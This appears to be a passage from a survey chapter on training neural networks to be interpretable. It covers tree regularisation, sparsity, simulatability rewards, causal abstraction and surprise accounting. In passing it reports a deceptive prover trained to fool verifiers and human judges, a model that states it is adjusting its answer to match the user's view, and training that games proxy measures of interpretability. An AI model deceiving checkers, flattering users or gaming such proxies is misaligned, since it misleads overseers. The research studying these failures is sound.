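*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced tree regularisation, the best-known penalty of this kind, and Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) describe it in more detail in *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*. They want a person to be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time, which is a stricter kind of simulatability. People can do this with a small decision tree, which is a series of yes-or-no tests that ends in a prediction at a "leaf", but not with a neural network.

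The method fits a decision tree to the network's own predictions during training. The penalty is the average number of tests between the top of the tree and the leaf that an example reaches. For example, suppose the first test in a pneumonia tree is whether severity is below 0.5, and the 50% of patients who pass it get the label "low risk". The second test is for asthma, and another 25% of patients get "low risk" there. A third test, whether severity is below 0.75, splits the rest into two leaves with 12.5% each. The average path length is

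0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.125 × 3 + 0.125 × 3 = 1.75 tests

If the leaves at depths 1, 2, 3 and 3 held 12.5%, 12.5%, 25% and 50% of patients instead, the average would be 2.625, but the tree would have just as many tests and take about as long to write down. Path length therefore measures the work of using a tree more than the length of its description. Wu and colleagues prefer path length to a count of all the tests because it allows a tree to have short paths for most patients and a few long ones for unusual cases. The 2021 version of *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* also tries the total count as a penalty. With that penalty, networks tended to go straight from complicated solutions to trivial ones as λ increased.

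Path length has no useful slope for gradient descent to follow. A small change to the network's parameters usually leaves the tree as it was, and occasionally changes it abruptly. Wu and colleagues therefore train a second, smaller network, the surrogate, to estimate the path length from the first network's parameters. It learns by minimising

(true path length − estimated path length)²

over parameter settings from recent training steps, with some random settings added. The main network then follows the slope of the estimate.

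The surrogate's estimate is another measure that training can exploit, because gradient descent can lower it without making the tree simpler. Wu and colleagues keep the surrogate accurate by retraining it as the main network changes. In a later version of the method, adding mixtures of recent parameter settings to the surrogate's training data cut its average squared error from 0.069 to 0.015. They also fit a real tree whenever they report a path length, so their results don't rely on the surrogate's estimates. On a speech task, training with the surrogate took 3,977 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 2,117 for an ordinary penalty on large parameters. Retraining the surrogate only occasionally reduced this to about 2,191 seconds.

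On artificial data with a known rule, the trees from strongly regularised networks usually recovered it. Seven of ten runs gave the same tree. Wu and colleagues describe the other three as similar, but one of those trees starts with a feature that was pure noise and shares only one feature with the majority tree.

Tree-regularised networks also predicted outcomes such as death and the need for a ventilator for 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis. At path lengths of 20 to 30, their AUC was 0.05 to 0.15 higher than that of networks with standard penalties on parameter size. Decision trees trained directly on the data couldn't match the tree-regularised networks' combination of accuracy and short paths. But 20 to 30 tests per prediction is a lot to work through by hand.

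### When the tree and the network disagree

A tree-regularised network is still a network, and the tree only approximates it. *Beyond Sparsity* reports that the two agree on about 85% to 90% of test cases. In later experiments by Wu and colleagues, agreement ranged from 81% for deaths in hospital to 93% for the onset of AIDS.

Wu and colleagues consider perfect agreement undesirable in one sense, because they want the network to do better than a small tree on difficult cases. The network can be more accurate than the tree only where they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 12 of 100 patients, and the network is right about nine of them and the tree about three. The network's six-point advantage in accuracy comes entirely from patients for whom the tree misdescribes what the network does. If the two always agreed, the hospital could use the tree and discard the network.

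The disagreements could also contain the rule that a doctor most needs to see. In the medical experiments, every leaf had to cover at least 1,000 training examples, or about 1% of the 100,852 hourly records behind the published sepsis trees. If a network had learned that pregnancy protects against death, and pregnant patients made up less than 1% of the records, the rule could not have a leaf of its own. The network could keep the rule without being penalized, because average path length doesn't count such exceptions as description length would.

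A tree can also show rules that the network doesn't follow. A sepsis specialist thought the tree for predicting ventilator use was sensible, because it relied on measures of breathing. The tree for deaths in hospital was odder, giving some young patients with no organ failure a high risk of death and some patients with organ failure a low one. Wu and colleagues took this as a sign that important variables were missing from the data. But the tree and the network agreed least on this outcome, so the network may not have followed the odd rule. Running the network on such patients would settle this. The specialist found the trees useful for reasoning, but the specialist's comments don't measure how well anyone could predict the network's output.

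One tree may not be enough for a complicated task. The 2021 version therefore also fits a separate tree for each group of patients, such as those in surgical and cardiac units, and mainly penalises the groups with the most complicated trees. Penalising the total complexity across groups instead can make training assign the same label to everyone in one group. An intensive-care doctor found the groups helpful because they matched how he already thought about patients. Agreement was still only 88% to 91% across six datasets.

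More generally, a developer could use transparency as a regulariser by choosing any type of algorithm that people understand and penalising networks that it can't imitate well. This appeals to some alignment researchers because it needn't take much more compute than ordinary regularisation, it doesn't require people to grade explanations, and each part of the method can be simple enough to explain without relying on another black box. Tree regularisation has the first two advantages but not the third, because its surrogate is itself a neural network.

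On this view, the penalty only has to make the network easier to inspect, so the tree can disagree with the network on some decisions. This is a reasonable hope, but these experiments test whether a tree can imitate the network's outputs. They don't show that the network's internal computation becomes easier to understand, because a very complicated computation can produce simple outputs. The unexplained cases also matter more in alignment than in many other uses. A doctor may want to know why one patient got a particular label, but an alignment researcher needs to know whether the network has any dangerous behaviour, including behaviour that rarely appears.

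### Sparsity as a stand-in for simplicity

A developer can also try to simplify the network itself by making it sparse, so that most of its connections are zero or most of its units are inactive. The oldest method is the L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the parameters, which pushes many of them to zero. But removing connections doesn't necessarily give a network a simple decision rule. Wu and colleagues used the L1 penalty as a comparison, and on images, strengthening it had little effect on path length until the network did no better than chance.

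Researchers at Anthropic tried to make individual neurons easier to read. A neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so knowing that it is active tells a reader little. In *Softmax Linear Units* (2022), Elhage and colleagues made the neurons in a layer compete by multiplying each one's value by its share under the softmax formula:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

For example, the values 4, 1, 1 and 1 become 3.48, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.04. In blind ratings, the share of neurons that researchers could readily interpret rose from about 35% to about 60%.

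SoLU reduced the models' performance, so Elhage and colleagues restored it by adding a normalisation step, which subtracts the average from the values and divides by their spread. Suppose an input gives four neurons values of 0.5, 0, 0 and 0. SoLU shrinks the first to 0.18, but the normalisation then turns the four values into 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same result it would give if the first value were much larger. Later layers therefore receive the weak signal at full strength. The researchers suspected that SoLU had made some features more readable by pushing others into small activations, where they were even harder to read. If so, the share of readable neurons would rise even if the network as a whole were no easier to understand.

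In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), OpenAI researchers forced most of a language model's weights to be exactly zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then removed parts of the model until they found the smallest circuit that could still do a simple task in Python code, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on general text.

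When the researchers replaced everything outside a circuit with average values, the circuit kept working, and when they removed the circuit, the model did much worse on the task. This is better evidence than a count of readable neurons, because the test would have detected information in unmeasured parts of the network. But a sparse model needs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as an ordinary one of the same ability. Larger models improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, although keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights remained difficult. Sparse autoencoders avoid the extra computation by describing a finished network sparsely, but they leave the network as complicated as before.

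### Rewarding a reader's success

All these penalties use some countable property of a model as a proxy for how easy it is to understand. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, instead measured how long people took to work out a model's prediction. Because experiments with people are slow, they first found many accurate models, then used the response times collected so far to choose which model to test next. The models whose predictions people worked out fastest tended to be simple in different ways on different datasets. This suggests that no single count, such as the number of nodes or features, can replace testing with people on every task.

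Training a large model needs far more feedback than people can give, so later work uses other models as readers. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models to write easily checked solutions to school mathematics problems. Training only for correct answers had made the solutions harder to check. A small "verifier" model learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, while a larger "prover" learns to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts. In other rounds, the prover learns to write wrong solutions that fool the verifier, so that the next verifier can learn to catch them.

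As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although no person had taken part in the training. They became worse at judging the deceptive prover's solutions, so its skill at persuading the verifier also worked on people. The helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for correct answers. A legible solution also isn't necessarily an explanation of the model. A reader can use it to check that the answer is right, but the model may have reached the answer in another way.

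In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward something closer to explanation quality, the faithfulness of a language model's chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes before its answer. In their main test, the prompt contains a question and a cue, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. A second language model, the simulator, reads the prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts what the first model would have answered without the cue. The reasoning counts as faithful if the prediction is right.

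When the simulator predicts incorrectly, the first model rewrites its reasoning to state explicitly that the cue influenced it. It has up to ten attempts to write a version from which the simulator predicts correctly. Training makes successful reasoning more likely and failed reasoning less likely. Each example's weight depends on whether the reasoning helped or misled the simulator, compared with its prediction from the answer alone.

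A simulator that always predicted "no influence" would often be right, because many cues don't change the answer. Hase and Potts therefore report

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator correctly identifies, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. The G-mean is the geometric mean of the two, so a simulator that always predicts "no influence" scores zero. Training raised the G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets. On one of them, a test of logical entailment, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false alarm rate stayed below 3%.

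The trained models still follow the cues. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat their husband's last doughnut and suggests that it wasn't. The trained model reasons that it was wrong, then writes that it will adjust its response to match the user's view, and answers "no". The reward doesn't favor some influences on an answer over others, so this counts as a success.

Part of the improvement carried over to six types of cue that training hadn't used, where the G-mean reached 81%. Ordinary reinforcement learning with the same reward but no rewriting step levelled off at around 67%. It also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133. A reward for readers' success can therefore make explanations longer, and a developer who wants them short may need a separate penalty on length.

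Other results were much weaker. When the cue pointed away from an answer, for example by marking it as incorrect, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57%. Hase and Potts also tested more general changes, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question. Predictions on these improved by about two points, but on two of four datasets the simulator improved just as much without reading the reasoning, because the model's answers had become more predictable and not because its reasoning had become more informative. Training on cues didn't help with these changes either. This training seems to have taught the models to report certain kinds of influence rather than to explain their answers in general.

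A reader can use an explanation to predict a model's output correctly even when the stated reason isn't the real one. Suppose nearly every asthmatic has an inhaler prescription, and a model bases its low risk scores on the asthma field, but its explanation cites the inhaler. If every altered record removes both, the reader will predict the new score correctly for the wrong reason. Only a record that changes one and keeps the other would expose the error. How informative a simulatability reward is, since it is based on these predictions, therefore depends on which altered records the reader is tested on.

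### Language models as readers

Hase and Potts used only language models as readers in their experiments. There is some support for using them in place of people. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) relies on earlier findings that simulatability scores from a model reader correlate positively with people's judgements of how useful explanations are. The mathematics results also show that training against a model reader can help people. But the correlation may not hold after training against the model reader.

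A model reader can also succeed without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict the labels that a text classifier would give. They chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them, so a reader who always gave the true label would score 50%. Readers who saw only the task description and the class names, without any explanations or classifier predictions, scored above 70% on several datasets. To do that, they had to match at least 40% of the classifier's errors.

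Adding explanations changed the scores only a little, whatever their content. One method explained the label "dentist" with words such as "dentistry" and "teeth". Another gave "scholarship" and "professor" as evidence against the label. Both methods averaged 71.2% on that group of professions. Explanations helped more when the labels were hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance. One of the four reader models, Llama-3.1-8B, didn't show the usual small improvement, so the choice of reader can affect the result.

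Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 0" is meant to make the reader learn from the explanations, but it also rewards explanations that simply name the class. Poché and colleagues tested this by writing explanations that, for example, paired "Class 0" with the concept "surgeon". These reveal nothing about how the classifier works, but they scored higher than every real method. Hiding the class names in the explanations wouldn't fully help, because a synonym can also reveal the class. The researchers recommend including a deliberately uninformative explanation of this kind in every comparison, using several reader models, and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong.

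Hase and Potts partly avoid the first problem. For their general questions, they keep only altered versions on which the simulator's own answer differs from the trained model's, so the simulator can't predict the model by solving the problem itself. But this also tailors the test to the simulator, and different questions may surprise a person.

The explanations that help a model reader may also differ from those that help a person. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), simple templates that quoted the most important sentence helped a model reader more than fluent rewrites did. A loss based on this reader's success would favour the templates. People might prefer the fluent version even if it helped them less, so asking them which explanation they like can't replace testing their predictions.

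Another approach is to train the stand-in on human behaviour. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses about 21,000 decisions that people made after reading a text and an explanation. Five small networks learn to predict those decisions from a language model's internal values, and their predictions supply the reward for training a model to write explanations. Because people differ, a stand-in that doesn't know who is reading can match at most 72.9% of individual decisions, which it would do by always predicting the most common decision for each explanation.

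This ties the reward to people more directly than using a general-purpose model as the reader does. But the 21,000 decisions are fixed, while training keeps producing new explanations, and the ones with the highest predicted scores may be unlike anything those people read. A developer would have to show the new explanations to new readers to find out whether the stand-in still predicts people's decisions.

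## Explanations as causal models of the network

A simulatability test uses only a model's outputs. Researchers with access to the network can also change a value inside it and check whether the explanation predicts what happens next. Causal abstraction is a formal version of this test that applies Woodward's idea of explanation by intervention to the parts of a network.

### Swapping one value

Suppose a network adds three numbers, and someone claims that it adds the first two and then adds the third. The claim has two parts. One is a high-level causal model, which is a short program with named steps:

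S = a + b

output = S + c

The other is an alignment, which lists the neurons that hold S. To test the claim, a researcher runs the network on a source input, (4, 5, 6), and records the values of those neurons. The researcher then performs an interchange intervention, running the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), but overwriting the same neurons with the recorded values. In the causal model, S is now 9 and c is still 3, so the answer should be 12. The network passes if it outputs 12 rather than 6 or 15, its ordinary outputs for the base and source inputs.

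The three networks below get their output by adding up their hidden neurons, so all of them are right on every ordinary input.

| Network | Hidden neurons | Neurons aligned with S | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | a + b, c | first | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| Q | a, b + c | first | 4 + 5 = 9 |
| R | a, b, c | first two | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |

Q fails because it adds b and c first. R passes, although it never adds a and b before adding c.

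In general, the causal model H is a causal abstraction of the network N at a variable V if, for every base and every source,

swap(H, base, source, V) = κ(swap(N, base, source, Π(V)))

Here Π(V) is the set of neurons aligned with V, and κ turns the network's output into an answer, for example by picking the most probable class. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) follows a definition by Beckers and Halpern in requiring an alignment to give each variable its own group of neurons and to put any remaining neurons in a leftover group. The definition is all-or-nothing, and *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this makes it awkward for explanations that are partly right. In practice, researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the percentage of swaps that come out as predicted.

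### Training on the swaps

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, turn this test into a loss. The causal model supplies the right answer for each swap, and the loss measures how far the network's answer is from it:

swap loss = sum over pairs of Loss(swap(H, base, source, V), swap(N, base, source, Π(V)))

Their smallest example is a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

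h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

and outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. It is right on all four possible inputs. The causal model aligns h₁ with the first input and h₂ with the second. Now take the base (0, 1) and overwrite h₁ with its value from the source (1, 0). Both variables are true, so the answer should be "true", but the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs "false". It had been relying on the small amount of x₂ in h₁ and of x₁ in h₂. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, which gives an accuracy of 81.25%. After one training step, all 32 succeed. Some x₂ remains in h₁, but no longer enough to change an answer, so the accuracy is 100% even though the loss is still above zero.

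Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on images of four handwritten digits. The top-left digit determines which of the other three to report. The test images contained only combinations that never appeared in training, such as a 2 in the top right.

| Training | Right answers on test images | Right swaps on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0% | 20.6% |
| Extra images made by swapping quarters | 90.9% | 92.0% |
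| Interchange intervention training | 93.9% | 94.9% |
| The same, without swaps between positions | 0.1% | 16.9% |

The full method also moves internal values from one position to another, so the network must handle a 2 in the top right without ever being shown one there. Without those moves, the network got 99.5% of swaps right on training images but failed on the test. Cutting up the images themselves worked nearly as well as the full method. Most of the benefit on this task therefore seems to come from new combinations that the causal model could label, rather than from training the network's internal structure.

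A language task gives better evidence about structure. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence entails or contradicts another. Adding recombined sentences to the training data made the answers almost perfect but left interchange accuracy very low. Interchange training brought both answer accuracy and interchange accuracy close to 100%. The causal model therefore described only the network that had interchange training, even though both networks gave almost the same answers.

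The gains on a navigation task were uneven. Exact solutions rose from 42% to 66% for objects of an unfamiliar size, but only from 0% to 0.3% for targets in an unfamiliar direction. Adding an objective that trained small classifiers to read the variables from the aligned neurons raised these figures to 75% and 15%.

Ordinary training can produce the same behavior through different mechanisms, so a loss term like this could affect which mechanism a network learns. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that all learned to track with 100% accuracy whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. The smallest set of units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

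The alignment also affects how well training works. In the digit task, each variable had to be aligned with the part of the layer directly above its own digit, and alignments near the output were ineffective. With BERT, aligning to the sixth layer or later worked much better than aligning to the first few. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025), which uses the method for patients with type 1 diabetes, also notes that different mappings can give different results.

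### What a loss of zero leaves open

If the swap loss is zero for every pair of inputs, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network at the chosen variable. None of the loss's terms can be negative, so a total of zero means that every term is zero and every swap gives the predicted answer. But training samples only some of the pairs, and the guarantee doesn't extend to other kinds of inputs.

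It also leaves out the remaining neurons. Suppose network P has two more hidden neurons, one equal to a and one equal to −a. They cancel out, so every swap of the first neuron still gives the right answer. But replacing only the new neuron that holds a with its source value changes the output for (1, 2, 3) from 6 to 9. The explanation doesn't mention that neuron, so a reader who trusted it would expect no change.

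Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, fix this with a stricter version of the training. It also swaps parts of the network that have no counterpart in the causal model, and penalises any change in the output:

strictness loss = sum over pairs of Loss(right answer for the base, swap(N, base, source, leftover part))

They trained small transformers until every aligned swap gave the predicted answer and no leftover swap changed the output on validation data. Transformers trained with the original loss also passed the aligned swaps, but parts outside their intended circuits often affected the output. With the strict loss, those parts had little effect. Researchers use the resulting networks, whose circuits are known, as a benchmark for explanation methods.

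Even the strict loss allows a leftover neuron that has the same value on every input. If a neuron is always 5 and the output depends on that 5, no swap will reveal the dependence. When Gupta and colleagues set leftover parts to their average values, the outputs stayed the same, but setting them to zero changed some outputs. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. Zeroing has the same weakness as deleting words from a review, since it can put the network in a state that never occurs in normal use.

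### A map that does the computing

Interchange training fixes the alignment in advance. In a network that wasn't trained this way, researchers have to find the variables, which are often spread over many neurons. So they train a map that rewrites a layer's values in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates, reverse the map, and run the rest of the network. The map is usually linear and only rotates or reflects the values.

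Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test rules out almost nothing if the map is unrestricted. Under four assumptions, for any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some map makes the algorithm an abstraction of the network, at least for swaps between values that real inputs produce. The assumptions are that the possible inputs are countable, that different inputs produce different values in every layer, that every layer has some state leading to each output, and that the network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.

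The proof works because a powerful enough map can identify the input from the layer's values. The map can then run the algorithm itself and, after a swap, put the network in whatever state gives the algorithm's answer. The proof doesn't apply to network Q because its hidden neurons take the same values for (1, 2, 3) and (1, 3, 2). But Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random real-valued parameters almost never give different inputs the same values, and they cite evidence that trained transformers rarely lose much information about the input.

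Their experiments suggest that training can find such maps. One task uses sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm first works out the order of the names and then picks one. With non-linear maps, interchange accuracy reached 100% on language models with random parameters. In a simpler task, the network must decide whether two pairs of inputs are both equal or both unequal, and a non-linear map scored over 80% on a random network. Because these networks were untrained, the high scores must have come from the maps.

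*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) connects the theorem to an older philosophical argument that a loose enough definition of "implementing" a program would let almost any physical system implement almost any program. Philosophers had hoped that causal and counterfactual requirements would block this argument. The paper treats the theorem as a stronger version of the argument.

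If a developer trained a network and a flexible map together, gradient descent could lower the loss by improving the map while the network kept computing its outputs in the same way. Model C from the pneumonia example avoids the penalty this way. Geiger and colleagues' original method prevents this by assigning particular neurons to each variable before training, so any rearranging of information has to happen inside the network, as part of its computation.

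### Restricting the map

The usual reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't apply to them, and in the experiment with names, their accuracy followed the language model's own progress during training much more closely. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't formalize the intuition. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher on the task than the network, so they may have learned part of it too.

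One argument for linearity is that each layer usually begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's values. The next layer can therefore immediately use a variable that lies along a straight direction, but not one that takes eight more layers of computation to read. This justifies linearity only partly, because several later layers can together read a variable that a single layer can't, and researchers have found features that networks store non-linearly. *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) trains non-linear maps with interchange interventions for such features.

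Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps link causally unrelated features that together behave like the variable in the causal model. More flexible maps increase the risk. In one of the paper's tasks, the gender of a sentence's subject could end up controlling whether the verb was singular or plural. The paper still recommends flexible maps when simple ones fail, provided researchers check whether the causal pathway is real.

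Another check is to test the map on inputs unlike those used to train it. When Sutter and colleagues trained the map on one set of names and tested it on another, interchange accuracy was low. A developer could require a map to work on new names, which would have ruled out the maps for random networks. But a map might also fail this test because it was trained on too little data, even if the network used the algorithm.

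A developer who trains the network has a better justification. If the loss requires a variable to be in the neurons or along the direction specified in the explanation, training puts it there, so it doesn't matter how networks normally store such variables. The restriction may reduce performance, and the developer can measure by how much.

### Several explanations that all pass

Even with a restricted map, more than one explanation can pass. Network R passes the test for "add a and b first" with its first two neurons aligned with S. It also passes the test for "add b and c first" with its last two neurons aligned with the sum of b and c, since 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 matches the second causal model's prediction of 1 + 11 = 12. The two explanations describe different orders of addition, and R follows neither. Requiring a single neuron for each sum would reject both. Allowing linear maps would accept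 both again, because a + b and b + c each lie along a straight direction in R's hidden values.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted such explanations in networks small enough to search thoroughly. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could do this, for example, by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for each of the two cases in which only one input is true.

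Testing only two candidate algorithms, they found 159 ways to align one or the other perfectly with the network. They also worked in the other direction, first finding parts of the network that could compute XOR alone and then interpreting their neurons. This gave 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 8 to 3,700 with the first approach and from 38 to 910,000 with the second. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

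Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't solve this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example with two neurons, A and B, that both copy an input X, and an output that is true if either neuron is. A circuit with only A and a circuit with only B both reproduce the output perfectly, and both are as small as possible. If A is set to 0 while X is 1, the circuit with only A predicts 0, but B keeps the real output at 1, so that circuit is ruled out. Setting B to 0 instead rules out the circuit with only B in the same way. More kinds of intervention can therefore rule out explanations that simplicity can't, but they may not rule out all of them, since the 159 alignments had already passed every swap in the test.

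It is less clear how serious the problem is in large models. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that circuits with little overlap can explain the same behaviour. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds different circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and reports that they are interchangeable in function, which would make the differences fairly harmless, but *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its alternative circuits are not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) finds that alternatives are common when a language model is unsure of its answer and less so when it is confident.

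Méloux and colleagues also consider a pragmatic reply, that an explanation only has to let people predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that describe different underlying quantities but make the same predictions, and this does no harm. The reply works if the rival explanations agree in every case that matters. But explanations that agree on every tested swap can disagree on an untested one, and in alignment the untested cases are often the dangerous ones. A developer who trains with the swap loss chooses which explanation the network will satisfy, but others may still fit it equally well, as with network R, whose swap loss for "add a and b first" is already zero.

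### Who writes the causal model

*Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) points out that interchange training relies on a researcher to supply the causal model. This is reasonable when people understand the structure of a task but can't write a program for all of it. In the digit task, the causal model looked up each digit's label and specified only what to do with the labels. Nobody had to explain how to recognise a handwritten digit, because the network learned to do that.

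The pneumonia records are a harder case. Doctors can say that asthma shouldn't lower a patient's risk, but calculating the loss requires the right answer for every swap. If a swap combines one patient's severity with another patient's age, the causal model has to give the risk for a patient who doesn't exist. The records don't contain an outcome for that patient, and doctors who could calculate the risk for every combination would have little need for the network. A causal model that overlooks pregnancy may also be wrong for pregnant patients, and training would then teach the network the same mistake.

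Trying many candidates doesn't help much either. Méloux and colleagues listed 56 formulas for XOR alone, and they note that no systematic method exists for choosing which algorithms to test on a larger network. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes improving a first guess by separating the inputs on which a causal model predicts the effects of swaps well from those on which it fails, then looking for what distinguishes the two groups. If a causal model of the pneumonia network failed mainly for pregnant patients, this could reveal the missing variable, provided the data included enough of those patients.

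Researchers can also derive the causal model from the network. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) replaces parts of a network with simpler mechanisms from a restricted set, then checks the resulting causal model with interchange interventions. A developer could turn this into a penalty by scoring a network on how well the best small causal model predicts the results of these interventions. This would be a causal counterpart of tree regularisation, and the developer would have to choose only a class of causal models, not the right algorithm. The penalty would accept model A, whose causal model is short and includes asthma, but a doctor who read that causal model would see the problem. The penalty would also share two of tree regularisation's weaknesses, since the search for the best causal model would have to run repeatedly during training and the result could omit a rule that affects very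 few patients.

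## Explanations that make behaviour unsurprising

Researchers who test an explanation by swapping values inside a network have to run it many times to see whether the explanation predicts the results. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants explanations that allow predictions without running the network. Someone with a good explanation could deduce from the network's weights roughly how often it gets the right answer, so its accuracy wouldn't surprise them.

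Test results can't provide this kind of explanation. Suppose a circuit outputs 1 on 1,000 random inputs. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) accept that this is very convincing evidence that the circuit nearly always outputs 1. But an experimenter could collect the same evidence from a circuit scrambled beyond recognition, so it doesn't show why the circuit behaves that way. A short proof would at least partly show why, because it would have to identify the features of the circuit that matter. For most complicated systems we can't find such a proof, so Christiano, Neyman and Xu look for a weaker kind of argument that is still based on the system's structure.

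### Presuming independence

Their starting point is a default. When nobody knows of a connection between two quantities, treat them as unrelated:

estimate of (X × Y) = (estimate of X) × (estimate of Y)

Christiano and colleagues call this the presumption of independence, and mathematicians often use it to guess at things they can't prove. For example, about one number in nine near 10,000 is prime, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, about one x in 85 starts a pair of primes two apart.

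The estimate changes when someone points out a connection. If x is an odd prime, then x + 2 is also odd, which makes it more likely to be prime. This and similar corrections raise the estimate by about 30%. The default estimate for x and x + 1 is also one in 85, but one of the two is always even, so both can be prime only when x is 2. ARC calls an argument a "heuristic explanation" if it combines the connections people have found with the presumption that there are no others.

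A heuristic estimator would be a program that turns such arguments into estimates. Christiano and colleagues list six properties it should have, such as agreeing with any proof it receives and ignoring repeated arguments, but they knew of no estimator with all six. True arguments could make even an ideal estimator less accurate. Suppose three unknown numbers are each +1 or −1, so the best estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that the first is +1 should raise the estimate to 1. But if the other two are both −1, the sum is −1, and the new estimate is further from it than the old one. Someone who chooses which true arguments to present can usually mislead the estimator like this.

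### Counting bits of surprise

ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) proposes a score for heuristic explanations:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains

An outcome with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise. If a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly, and coin flips would do so once in 2²⁰ attempts, its success carries 20 bits. Suppose an explanation relies on six facts about the network, each as likely to be false as true. Stating them takes 6 bits. If, given those facts, the network had an even chance of getting all 20 answers right, 1 bit of surprise remains. The total is 7 bits, which is 13 fewer than without the explanation. A list of the 20 answers would leave no surprise, but stating it would take 20 bits, so the total would not fall.

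ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. It looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of input values.

| What the explanation points out | Cost in bits | Surprise that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

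Knowing that the last gate is an OR gate helps a lot, because an OR gate outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. The full pattern is that the bottom half of the circuit computes the exact negation of the top half, so one half is always true and the last gate always outputs TRUE.

The total has the same form as description length, but it scores explanations rather than descriptions. "Always TRUE" is a very short description of the circuit's outputs, but it isn't an explanation in ARC's sense because it doesn't derive the outputs from the gates.

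ARC hopes to find explanations of neural networks by using gradient descent to lower the total surprise. Judging by the circuit, this could be difficult. Noticing the pattern of NOT gates adds 15 bits to the total and removes barely more than 15. The final explanation needs that pattern, but a search that followed only clear improvements could miss it.

In this proposal, gradient descent on the surprise adjusts the explanation, while ordinary training adjusts the network. A developer could also use the score to train the network, as an explanation-based regulariser, but the obvious versions fail. Penalising total surprise favours a network that guesses, because chance-level performance is unsurprising and needs no explanation. Rewarding the bits saved favours needless complication. The circuit saves 233 bits even though it only outputs a constant.

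In discussions of its earlier work on extracting what models know, ARC also worried that changing a model's regularisation to make it more interpretable could, in the worst case, make it much less capable. For example, neurons that respond to several unrelated things may work better. ARC therefore wanted an argument that any change to the loss would leave performance intact. The evidence is mixed, since weight-sparse models need far more computation but ExpO caused almost no loss of accuracy.

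### Proving how accurate a network is

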